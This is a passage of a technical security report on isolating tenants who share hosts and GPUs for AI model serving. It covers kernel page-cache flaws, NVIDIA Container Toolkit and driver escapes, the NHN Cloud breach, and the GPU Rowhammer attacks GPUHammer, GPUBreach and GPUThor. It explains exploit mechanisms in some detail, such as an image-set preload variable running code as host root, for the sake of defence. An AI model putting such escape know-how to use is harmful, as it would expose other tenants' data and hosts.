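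Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems in the kernel. Both check the request when the kernel creates the connection, whichever call the program used. On a host with neither system active, a program can still create the connection with the older call. The update needed only a restart of Docker, so it was useful while distributors were still preparing their patches. It did not help Kubernetes nodes that use a different container runtime, so their operators had to apply their own profile.

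User namespaces, which Docker leaves off by default, map a container's root user to an ordinary user on the host. In dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a member of the team that runs build machines for the open-source project GNOME tested this defence with Podman, an alternative to Docker. Theori's script changed the cached file and gave the tester root access inside the container, but on the host the process still belonged to an ordinary user and couldn't change system files. The article first concluded that the defence had worked. An update a day later added that containers with common layers could still run the changed program, because user namespaces do not divide the page cache between containers.

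Kubernetes made user namespaces for pods a stable feature in version 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) announced six days before the disclosure. The owner of each pod has to turn them on. In early versions, the node had to change the owner of every file in an attached volume, so pods with large volumes were slow to start. The kernel now translates the ownership when it attaches the volume, so large model weights no longer cause this delay. But the node's own software, including the container runtime, still runs as root, according to Kubernetes (2026), which announced a separate feature that changes this. That feature reached beta in version 1.37. The GNOME test did not include Im's attack through runc, so it is not evidence that user namespaces for pods would stop that attack.

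A read-only host system did not protect Talos because the attack never wrote to the disk. Using a separate kernel helped because each kernel has its own page cache. A provider can do this by running each tenant in a virtual machine or by using gVisor or Kata Containers, which put another kernel between a container and the host. Im recommends such a boundary for any workload that needs strict isolation.

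Ordinary containers can offer more protection than the demonstrations suggest if they are configured carefully. Providers would have blocked Copy Fail before anyone knew about it if they had limited their model servers to the types of connection those servers use, and enforced the limit with AppArmor or SELinux as well as seccomp. Sidero Labs plans to remove AF_ALG from Talos by default for this reason. Limiting connections this way also reduces exposure to other flaws in parts of the kernel that a model server never uses.

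### One bug or a recurring class

An earlier kernel flaw, Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847), also let ordinary users change cached files that they were only allowed to read. Disclosed in 2022, it was an error in how the kernel handled pipes, which pass data between programs. According to *copy.fail*, the software company Replit found that changes made through Dirty Pipe were immediately visible in every container on the same host. Im's attack through runc closely followed one that the monitoring company Datadog had published for Dirty Pipe.

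On 7 May 2026, eight days after Copy Fail, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) describes as another way for ordinary users to become root by changing the page cache. It combines two flaws in the kernel's network code, CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Kim had planned to wait for patches, but someone else revealed the flaws first. A day after publication, the main version of Linux had a fix for only one of the two. Microsoft (2026) reported that it was investigating an active campaign involving Dirty Frag.

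In *Dirty Frag*, Dani groups Dirty Pipe, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag into one class. In each, the kernel avoids copying data by passing a reference to a page in memory, and other kernel code then writes to that page by mistake. *copy.fail* uses a broader definition that includes Dirty Cow (CVE-2016-5195), which depended on exact timing. Developers fixed each of these flaws, but containers on the same host continued to share one page cache.

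A few such flaws in ten years may be an acceptable risk for a company that runs only its own containers and patches quickly. For a provider that runs customers' code, the risk depends heavily on how many days pass between a disclosure and the patch. Some operators also leave machines unpatched for years. In 2026, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* warned that attackers were still using a different container escape, from 2022, on unpatched machines.

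Dirty Frag also showed the limits of blocking one interface at a time. The University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* warned that operators who had disabled the affected encryption code to stop Copy Fail were still vulnerable. They had to find a second workaround within days of the first.

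## NVIDIA Container Toolkit and NHN Cloud: the software that connects containers to GPUs

Copy Fail was a flaw in Linux's code, so it affected containers with or without a GPU. Containers with a GPU also rely on two pieces of NVIDIA software that have full privileges on the host. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit prepares each container just before it starts, and the container calls the kernel-mode GPU driver while it runs. In 2024 and 2025, NVIDIA fixed three serious flaws in the toolkit, each of which allowed a container escape. In December 2026, the South Korean company NHN Cloud reported that an attacker had used a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to break into its data centre in Gwangju.

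### Why a GPU container needs help from the host

On Linux, a program reaches a GPU by opening device files, which connect it to the driver instead of to data on a disk. A new container has neither these files nor the host's `libcuda.so`, and it can't add them itself because attaching files requires a capability that Docker doesn't grant. A container with that capability could also loosen many of its other restrictions. A process with the host's privileges therefore has to put the files in place before the model server starts.

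The Open Container Initiative's runtime standard provides for this with hooks, which are programs that the container runtime runs at set points in a container's life. The toolkit registers several of them, as the cloud security company Wiz explains in *NVIDIAScape*. In outline, a GPU container starts in four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Privileges | What the image's author controls |
|---|---|---|---|
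| Preparation | The runtime sets up the container's files and kernel namespaces | Root on the host | The files and the default settings |
| GPU set-up | The toolkit's hooks add device files and driver libraries | Root on the host | The files that the hooks work on and, before a fix in 2025, some of the hooks' own settings |
| Confinement | The runtime switches to the container's file system, removes capabilities and turns on seccomp | Root on the host until the restrictions apply | Very little |
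| Running | The model server starts | Only what the container allows | The whole program |

The GPU set-up is the most delicate stage. The hooks run as root on the host, outside the container's restrictions, but they have to find and change files in the container's file system, which already holds whatever the image's author, possibly a stranger, put there. A hook can also inherit environment variables, which are named settings that one program passes to the next. Images routinely set these for their own server, for example to tell it where to find a library.

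### Three flaws in the toolkit

Researchers at Wiz disclosed the first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. It involved the compatibility library that an image can include for hosts with older drivers. The toolkit looked for this library in the image's files, checked the path and then attached whatever the path led to. A crafted image could change where the path led between the check and the attachment, causing the toolkit to attach the host's file system to the container. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

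The container had read-only access to the host's files, but these can include other tenants' model weights and passwords. They also include the socket, a kind of file through which programs send commands to the container runtime. A program can use a socket even on a read-only file system, so the attacker could command the runtime to start a new container in privileged mode and take over the host.

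NVIDIA's fix in version 1.16.2 was incomplete because a crafted image could still get past the check. NVIDIA gave the remaining vulnerability its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and fixed it in version 1.17.4 in February 2025. Operators who installed the first fix the day it came out therefore remained vulnerable for more than four months.

As part of the second fix, the toolkit stopped attaching compatibility libraries from images by default. Some users needed them, so NVIDIA brought the feature back in version 1.17.5 through a separate hook. That hook contained the third flaw, CVE-2025-23266.

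The runtime runs this hook after it has created the container's mount namespace but before it switches to the container's file system. According to Wiz, hooks at this point inherit environment variables from the image unless configured not to. An attacker could therefore use the image to set a standard Linux variable that makes a program load an extra library first. The hook's working directory was the image's top directory, so it found the attacker's library there and ran its code as root on the host. The image needed only three lines of build instructions and the library.

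In this case, the toolkit wrongly applied variables set in the image to its own hook. NVIDIA stopped such variables from reaching the hook in version 1.17.8.

| Flaw | What the toolkit wrongly trusted | Affected versions | Fixed version | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | That a path in the image still led to the same place after the check | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incompletely | 9.0 |
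| CVE-2025-23359 | The same | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Environment variables set by the image | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 9.0 |

The toolkit can also work with the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard in which a description lists in advance which devices and files to add to a container. CVE-2024-0132 did not affect containers that used CDI, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only those containers. An operator who had switched to CDI to avoid CVE-2024-0132 could therefore have been exposed to CVE-2025-23266 earlier than operators who had kept the default.

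On Kubernetes, many administrators install the toolkit through the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's program for setting up GPU nodes. Sources disagree about which GPU Operator version fixed CVE-2025-23266. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as affected, while the security site BeyondMachines lists it as the fixed version. Wiz's workaround is for versions before 25.3.1, so its list is probably wrong. Administrators can confirm that a node has the fix by checking that its toolkit is at least version 1.17.8.

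Operators who could not update immediately could turn off the hook. But on nodes where the driver is too old for the image's version of CUDA, such as node B in the earlier example, a server then has to load the compatibility library itself, or it fails to start.

### Why an image was enough

Anyone who could get a vulnerable machine to start their image could exploit these flaws. Copy Fail required the attacker to run a program inside a container, whereas CVE-2025-23266 let the attacker's code run before the container's own program started. The container's seccomp filter and reduced capabilities did not restrict that code, because the hook was outside the container.

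Wiz recommends first patching hosts that run public images or images from people the operator does not trust. Security teams often start with machines that are reachable from the internet, but Wiz advises against that here. The attack arrives inside an image that the machine downloads itself, so a firewall that blocks every incoming connection does not stop it.

A company that runs only its own software is still at some risk. An attacker could persuade one of its developers to try a malicious image, or break into a registry the company downloads from. Digests don't help if the developer chose a malicious image, but it helps to let machines run only images signed by the company's own build team, as long as the team doesn't build on a malicious base image.

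A provider that runs customers' images can't use such a rule, because its business is running code it did not write. Suppose the hospital and the law firm both rent containers on one machine with a vulnerable toolkit. An attacker who has taken over the law firm's account can submit a crafted image through the provider's normal sign-up page or programming interface. When the provider's software starts the image, the attacker becomes root on the host and can read the hospital's prompts and copy or alter its model weights. Wiz had already used CVE-2024-0132 in this way to reach customer data at the hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

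Wiz reported CVE-2025-23266 to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for demonstrating unknown flaws. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, and Wiz published the technical details two days later. *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes NVIDIA's warning that an attacker could gain extra privileges, read or change data and take services down. BeyondMachines found no evidence at the time that attackers were using the flaw.

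### The 2026 retest

A year later, some providers had still not installed the fix. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis tested "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. From April to July 2026, the firm tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and looked more briefly at many other providers that rent out single machines.

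To check for CVE-2025-23266, the team built an image containing a harmless library. If the toolkit's hook loaded the library, the library recorded which process had loaded it and with what privileges. A second program in the image looked for this record when the container started. The record is better evidence than a version number because it shows that the hook ran code from the image.

At several providers, the team escaped from the container and got root on the surrounding virtual machine, but did not try to break out of the virtual machine. Nanos and colleagues concluded that platforms that separate customers only by containers are much less secure than those that put each container in a virtual machine.

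They don't say how many providers failed, so their results can't show how common the flaw still is. The danger also depends on who else uses the virtual machine. A tenant who is its only user gains little from the escape, and many such tenants already have root there. If several tenants have containers in the same virtual machine, the escape exposes all of them.

One provider had a more dangerous arrangement, in which tenants shared nodes and parts of the control plane. It used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but vCluster's documentation recommends separate nodes. The software on the cluster, including the GPU Operator, was more than two years out of date. The network rules did not block traffic between tenants by default, and anyone on the internet could reach the kubelet on every node.

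Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to run code in another tenant's containers. They built one in an afternoon, and it worked when they tried it on a second tenant account of their own. The provider eventually fixed the problems, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations.

Another tenant on that cluster sold access to open-weight language models. An attacker could have read prompts from that tenant's users and changed the answers they received. Changed answers are especially dangerous for users of coding agents, because an agent that runs commands without asking could carry out the attacker's instructions on the user's computer.

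SemiAnalysis recommends that providers join an NVIDIA programme that tells members about flaws before publication, so that they can prepare updates and patch sooner after disclosure. Membership would not have helped the providers in the retest, because they had not installed a fix that had been public for at least nine months.

### The driver stays exposed after start-up

Updating the toolkit does not make the driver safe. In the same tests, Microsoft's Kubernetes service on Azure passed the toolkit check but ran an NVIDIA driver older than SemiAnalysis's recommended minimum.

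The toolkit's hooks finish before the model server starts, but the server keeps calling the driver while it runs to reserve GPU memory, load the weights and start calculations. `libcuda.so` passes most of these requests to the kernel-mode driver through `ioctl`, a system call that carries device-specific commands. If the kernel-mode driver mishandles a malformed request, an attacker may be able to change the kernel's memory.

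The security company Quarkslab demonstrated this with two bugs in the open-source version of NVIDIA's driver, which NVIDIA released in 2022 and has recommended for consumer and server hardware since 2024. One bug was in the main driver module and the other in the module that manages memory shared between the processor and the GPU. Quarkslab's researchers started with an unprivileged process and gained the ability to read and write the kernel's memory.

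That memory holds the kernel's record of each process's user, capabilities and namespaces, so an attacker who can write to it can remove a container's restrictions. Quarkslab's attack began with a local process, not specifically one in a container, but a process in a container with the GPU's device files can make the same kind of request. A container without these files normally can't call the driver, but it is still at risk if it shares a kernel with one that can.

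Seccomp offers little protection here. An operator could block ioctl, but then the model server could not use the GPU. Seccomp can also filter ioctl calls by command number, but it can't examine the data in memory that a command refers to, and malformed data often triggers bugs. The measures that would have blocked Copy Fail are practical because a model server doesn't need AF_ALG, but it does need the GPU driver.

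NVIDIA regularly fixes flaws of this kind. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33219, in which a calculation in the Linux kernel module could produce a number too large to store. An attacker could use the error to run code with higher privileges. The flaw affected four driver series, including 570 and 580, and had a severity score of 7.8, the same as Copy Fail.

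To install a new driver, an operator has to stop every program using the machine's GPUs. Each model server then has to reload its weights, which can take minutes for a large model. A provider with many tenants on one machine interrupts all of them at once, so it has a reason to delay the update. It can reduce the disruption by running copies of each server on several nodes and updating one node at a time.

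If the provider assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the kernel-mode driver runs in that machine's own kernel, so a driver flaw alone does not give an attacker control of the hypervisor. If several virtual machines share a GPU through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, the hypervisor also runs an NVIDIA component, the Virtual GPU Manager. According to eSecurity Planet, a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, CVE-2025-33220, could allow a malicious virtual machine to compromise the hypervisor.

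### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud runs South Korea's national AI data centre in Gwangju. It has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea and other public bodies, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud published a notice about a break-in.

Citing the notice, Lee Jun-young (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business* that the first attempt took place at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker used a vulnerability in NVIDIA's GPU driver to get into a container in the Gwangju data centre. NHN Cloud also found signs that some customers' virtual servers on a hypervisor the attacker had compromised had communicated with outside systems. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) adds that NHN Cloud found malicious code on some of its hypervisors.

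At that point NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Then, on 8 December, its sister company NHN Payco, which runs a digital wallet, announced that it had lost data on about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The data left Payco's servers between about 2 and 6 p.m. on 5 December, more than six days after the first attempt. In a report for the news agency Yonhap, Lee Hak-beom (2026) traced the leak to the attack on NHN Cloud.

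Payco encrypted the users' names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers, and its investigation found that the attacker had not obtained the keys. Dates of birth, sex, nationality and an identifier that links a person's records across services were not encrypted. For some users, the attacker also took encrypted national registration numbers and copies of identity documents, but the company found no leak of passwords or card details. The encryption added protection that did not depend on the cloud provider's isolation. Encryption is harder to use for a language model, because the model server needs the prompts and weights in readable form while it runs.

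#### The missing steps

NHN Cloud said the attacker got in through a driver flaw but did not identify it. KBY Technologies notes that the early reports gave no CVE number, driver version or required privileges, and that NHN Cloud had not linked the breach to the Container Toolkit. NVIDIA had disclosed five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September. ThreatRoundup suggests that operators install the updates for those flaws, but says it is unknown whether the attacker used any of them. Reports on 8 and 9 December did not name the flaw either.

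The company's account of the entry is also hard to interpret. A program normally has to be running on a machine to call its GPU driver, so a driver flaw usually helps an attacker escape a container rather than enter one. The attacker may have started in their own container, perhaps as a customer or with a stolen account, and used the flaw to reach another. Or the notice may have described several steps as one. The public reports don't show which happened.

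The most important gap is how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. If the containers ran directly on the machines that hosted the virtual servers, control of the kernel could have given the attacker control of the hypervisor. If the containers ran inside virtual machines, the attacker needed another way out, such as a flaw in the virtual GPU software. KBY Technologies considers a path through the host's kernel plausible but stresses that NHN Cloud has not confirmed it.

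The attacker could also have gone through the systems that manage the data centre. Lee Hak-beom reports that, according to Payco, the attacker used a software vulnerability to gain administrator rights and then installed malware in the area that manages the servers. ThreatRoundup reports that NHN Cloud disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked access rights that it believed had leaked. An attacker with a management account might be able to log in to a hypervisor without breaking its isolation.

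These measures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the attacker could have compromised the management tool after reaching the hypervisors, and companies often replace passwords as a precaution. If the attacker crossed from a container to the hypervisor through a flaw in NVIDIA's software, other providers need to patch that software and reconsider how they share GPUs. If the attacker got in with stolen credentials, providers need to make management accounts inaccessible from the machines that run customers' code. In that case, a stronger boundary around each container would have helped only if it had prevented the theft.

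#### Detecting an attack through the GPU

Six days passed between the first known attempt and the theft of Payco's data, so NHN Cloud might have prevented the leak by detecting the intrusion sooner. In a report by Han Su-min (2026) for the news agency News1, Hong Jun-ho, a professor of security engineering at Sungshin Women's University, argued that AI data centres should monitor more than servers and networks. Hong recommended watching for unusual GPU use, unauthorised computing jobs, changes to administrator rights and data transfers to outside systems, and keeping separate audit records for each layer of the data centre.

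Unusual GPU use would reveal someone stealing computing time, but it might not reveal a driver exploit, which may need only a few requests and little of the GPU's capacity. Outgoing traffic is probably the better signal for a model server, which usually has few reasons to contact unfamiliar addresses. KBY Technologies recommends allowing GPU nodes only the outgoing connections their work requires. The provider has to enforce this limit outside the node, for example on a network switch, because an attacker with root on the host can change the node's own firewall rules.

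## GPU Rowhammer attacks: what separates programs that share a graphics processor

Containers on one GPU share its memory chips as well as its driver, so a hardware flaw can affect them even if all the software is correct. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published three attacks that exploit one such flaw, Rowhammer. A program that rapidly accesses parts of the GPU's memory can change data stored next to them, even if that data belongs to someone else. In the experiments, the attacks ruined the accuracy of AI models, exposed other programs' memory and gave the attacker root access to the host.

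All three attacks worked on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers found no Rowhammer errors on the data-centre GPUs they tested. The risk to a provider depends on which GPUs it uses and how it divides them among tenants.

### Three ways to share a GPU

Processes that share an NVIDIA GPU take turns by default. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, explains that a hardware scheduler gives each process a slice of time. Kubernetes normally assigns a whole GPU to one container. To use time-slicing instead, an administrator defines several "replicas" of a GPU, and Kubernetes gives each replica to a pod as if it were a separate GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*.

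Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs programs from several processes on the GPU at the same time, which helps when each program is too small to keep it busy. Kubernetes again hands out replicas of the GPU, but NVIDIA's software limits each replica to an equal share of the memory and computing units.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced in 2020 with the A100 data-centre GPU, splits a GPU's hardware into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own computing units, memory channels and part of the L2 cache, a fast on-chip memory that all computing units would otherwise share. Kubernetes can assign each instance to a container as if it were a small GPU.

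| Method | Memory | Computing time | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces in the same memory chips | Programs take turns | One program's failure can stop others |
| MPS | Separate address spaces, with limits set in software | Programs run at the same time, with limits set in software | One program's failure can stop others |
| MIG | Separate memory channels and cache | Separate computing units | The hardware confines most faults to one instance |

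NVIDIA's guide warns that time-slicing provides no memory isolation between replicas, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* has a similar warning. Each process still has its own GPU address space, as Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach*. The GPU uses page tables to translate a program's addresses into positions in the memory chips, and the kernel-mode driver sets up separate page tables for each process. A program therefore normally has no address that leads to another program's data.

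Time-slicing lacks a hardware partition, so different tenants' data can lie side by side in the same chip. One program can also use up memory that the others need, as Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* mentions. Some schedulers limit each program's memory in software. NVIDIA's *GPU Time-Slicing* describes how Run:ai, a scheduler NVIDIA owns, divides the memory according to the fraction of the GPU that each program requests.

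Separate address spaces also don't help if a GPU passes memory from one program to the next without clearing it. In 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did this with local memory, a small working area inside the GPU. Their attack, LeftoverLocals, read what the previous program had left there and used it to reconstruct a language model's answers. They did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs.

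### Which models fit on part of a GPU

The hospital and the law firm each need 16 GB for a copy of their model with 8 billion parameters. If the provider splits an 80 GB H100 into seven instances, each has about 10 GB, which is too little. A 20 GB instance holds the weights and leaves at most 4 GB for everything else, mainly the KV cache. A model built like Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token needs

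2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes,

so 4 GB holds about 30,000 tokens. All the requests that the server is processing have to share that space, and a few long contracts could fill it.

Compressing the weights to one byte per parameter would let the model fit in a 10 GB instance with 2 GB to spare. A model with 70 billion parameters needs several whole GPUs at two bytes per parameter, so dividing a GPU is mainly relevant to small models.

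The A6000 has 48 GB of memory and does not support MIG, but a provider could use time-slicing or MPS to run both customers' servers on it. The two copies of the weights would take 32 GB, leaving 16 GB for the caches. The hospital's and the law firm's data would be in the same memory chips.

### Slowdowns and crashes

With time-slicing, the hospital's server has to wait while the law firm's runs. Run:ai's slices last 250 milliseconds by default, according to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*. To generate a token, the server has to read nearly all of the model's weights. The A6000 can read at most 768 GB per second, so each token takes at least

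16 GB ÷ 768 GB per second ≈ 0.021 seconds.

At that speed, the server can generate about 12 tokens for one user in a slice. If both servers are busy, the hospital's user sees those tokens, then a quarter-second pause, and the whole answer takes about twice as long as it would on an unshared GPU.

MPS avoids the pauses because both servers run at once. It can limit how much memory and how many computing units each server uses, but not how much memory bandwidth. Generating text depends heavily on bandwidth, so one busy server can still slow down the other. MIG gives each instance its own memory channels, which makes its speed more predictable, but an instance can't use another instance's idle capacity.

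According to Colfax Research's *Sharing NVIDIA® GPUs at the System Level*, neither time-slicing nor MPS isolates faults, so one process's failure can crash others. On the A6000 and related cards, an uncorrectable memory error ends every program running on the GPU, which then needs a reset. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine such an error to the program that encountered it.

### GPUHammer: damaging a model with one bit

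Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. When a program reads data, the chip activates the row that holds it, and neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If a program activates a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip.

Page tables can't prevent Rowhammer attacks because they control which data a program may access, and the attacker accesses only its own. The electrical disturbance reaches another tenant's data because the driver has placed the two tenants' data in neighbouring rows. Memory chips defend against this by detecting rows with unusually many activations and refreshing their neighbours early. But they can track only a limited number of rows at once, so attackers activate many others as decoys.

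Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade before Lin and colleagues, in GPUHammer, first produced it in the memory of a separate graphics card. They tested four memory banks on each of three GPUs, spending 30 hours on each bank. The A6000 had eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank tested, and each flip took at least 12,300 activations of a row. The A100 and the RTX 3080, a laptop GPU, had no flips.

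In the next test, an attacker and a victim shared the same A6000 through time-slicing. The victim ran one of five image-recognition models and used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. That reuse helped the attacker steer the model's weights into a memory row with a known weak bit.

The damage depended on which part of a number the bit belonged to. The weights were in FP16, a 16-bit format in which an ordinary number has the size

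2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024),

where *e* is the exponent and *m* the fraction. Changing the highest bit of *e* from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and this one huge number can swamp the rest of the calculation.

Two of the flips hit that bit, and each reduced the accuracy of all five models from between 57% and 80% to less than 0.5%. The attacker had up to 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight were enough on average to destroy almost all of the accuracy. Two other flips changed only the fraction and had almost no effect.

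The experiment did not include language models, but these often use BF16, whose highest exponent bit is in the same position as FP16's, so the same flips could cause similar damage. The provider might notice if a model suddenly produced nonsense, but would have little reason to suspect another tenant.

The attack worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra data that lets the GPU repair a single flipped bit. On the A6000, it takes up about 6% of the memory, or 3 GB, and Lin and colleagues found that it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA advised customers to turn ECC on, as TechRepublic reported in *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*.

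### GPUBreach: reading other programs' memory

GPUHammer could damage data but not read it. In GPUBreach, the Toronto team attacked the page tables, which the GPU keeps in the same memory as programs' data. The attacker's program placed one of its own page tables in a row with a weak bit, then flipped the bit. The damaged entry now pointed to another page table, which the program could edit to give itself access to any address in the GPU's memory.

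The attack removed the separation between address spaces. The flaw is in the hardware, but the driver made it easier to exploit by placing page tables close to ordinary data. Lin and colleagues recommend that NVIDIA keep the two apart.

Researchers tried several attacks on an A6000 with ECC off. In one, the victim used NVIDIA's software for a new kind of encryption, which kept a secret key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. The attacker recovered the whole key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The researchers also copied some of a language model's weights, which are a much easier target because they stay in memory as long as the server runs.

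Another attack changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. This reduced the accuracy of the same five image models to about 0.1% but changed their speed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not reveal the attack, because it leaves them unchanged. Checking the container image's digest would not reveal it either, as with Copy Fail.

The last attack reached the host. A GPU can read and write some of the computer's ordinary memory, and a hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which parts. The IOMMU has to permit the areas where the GPU leaves messages for its driver. NVIDIA's driver accepted these messages without checking the lengths they contained. An attacker who controlled the GPU's memory could therefore write a false message that made the driver overwrite other parts of the kernel's memory, and so become root. The team found the weakness in driver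 versions from 545 to 580 and recommended that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU.

The attack on the host matters even if only one tenant uses the GPU, because other tenants may have containers on the same host. According to Lin and colleagues, GPUBreach also works under MPS. It works only when ECC is off, but they found two cloud companies that rented out such workstation cards with ECC off by default.

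### GPUThor: defeating error correction

ECC had stopped the earlier attacks because they caused so few bit flips that two almost never occurred close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) causes thousands of times as many. It activates the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows, whereas earlier attacks activated both equally often, and it times these activations to avoid the chip's defence.

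The team ran the old and new methods on four banks of each of four workstation GPUs, for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off. They also measured how long a complete attack took, from searching for weak bits to gaining root access to the host.

| GPU | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | Full attack with GPUHammer | Full attack with GPUThor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
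| A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The ECC on these cards appears to use one byte of check data for every 16 bytes. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different bit. When that happens, the GPU flips that fourth bit too, reports a successful correction and continues with the wrong data.

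The team could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, which they owned. They had rented the other three cards from a cloud company that did not let them enable ECC. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported root access with ECC enabled on all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only on the A6000.

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not correct, and one that it wrongly "corrected". The detected errors came about once an hour. Each one crashed every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Lin and colleagues assumed that a cloud company needs 0.3 hours to bring a machine back. With an error after every 1.02 hours of operation, the share of time lost is

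0.3 ÷ (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 22.7%,

or about 5.5 hours a day. An attacker who never reads any data could therefore still make a shared card almost useless to its other tenants.

The errors also made the page-table attack possible again. When the GPU detects an error it can't correct, it lets programs run for about 10 milliseconds before stopping them. This was long enough for the attacker's program to use the damaged page table and become root on a host with the IOMMU off. The one wrongly corrected error caused no crash, and the attack that used it worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final step took less than two minutes.

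In this test, the attacker was the only user of the GPU. Other tenants' programs would make it harder to predict where data ends up in memory, so the attack may be less reliable on a busy shared card. But a tenant who rents a whole A6000 in a container works under the same conditions as the test. If that tenant gained root access to the host, any other tenant's containers on that machine would be exposed.

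### Do the attacks work on data-centre GPUs?

Large providers mostly run language models on GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use stacked memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory instead. GPUHammer caused no bit flips on an A100. The GPUThor team did not test the A100 but found no flips on the A30, a smaller data-centre GPU with HBM.

The type of memory can't be the whole explanation, because GPUThor also failed on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards that use GDDR6. The A10 has the same chip design as the A6000. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory on these cards either has different defences, which a better attack might overcome, or isn't vulnerable. They tested only 1 GB of memory on each card, so there could be weak bits elsewhere.

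HBM may still be vulnerable. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which other researchers flipped bits in an older generation of HBM after around 20,000 activations, not many more than the A6000 needed. The A100 also has the same general class of ECC as the A6000, so triple flips could get past it. The Next Web cited this argument when it suggested that an attack on the A100 might be possible. However, an attacker would first have to cause such flips, and none of the three papers reports any flips on the A100 or any tests on the H100 or its successors.

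On current evidence, Rowhammer is an urgent problem for providers that run customers' code on A4000 to A6000 cards. For providers with A100s or H100s, the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit and driver are a more pressing concern than Rowhammer.

### NVIDIA's advice

NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised it for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but together with the IOMMU and no longer as a complete solution. It also recommends data-centre products where security matters most, and asks operators to review how they share GPUs and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update can't fully fix the problem.

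According to OSG, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. This is true of the detected errors, but GPUThor's silent error led to root access with the IOMMU on. That was only one of 95 errors, so the IOMMU still makes the attack much harder. NVIDIA could close this route by making its driver check the messages it receives from the GPU, as GPUBreach recommends.

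Monitoring helps because an attacker usually causes many correctable errors while searching for useful ones. However, the GPUThor team found that the GPU's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so operators should set alarms for a sudden rise rather than a high total.

A lasting fix needs new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts the activations of every row. Until then, the safest course is to run only trusted code on the four vulnerable cards. Giving each tenant a whole card keeps tenants' data on separate memory chips, but it doesn't stop the attack on the host. The researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, which would let less skilled attackers carry out the attack.

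### What MIG leaves shared

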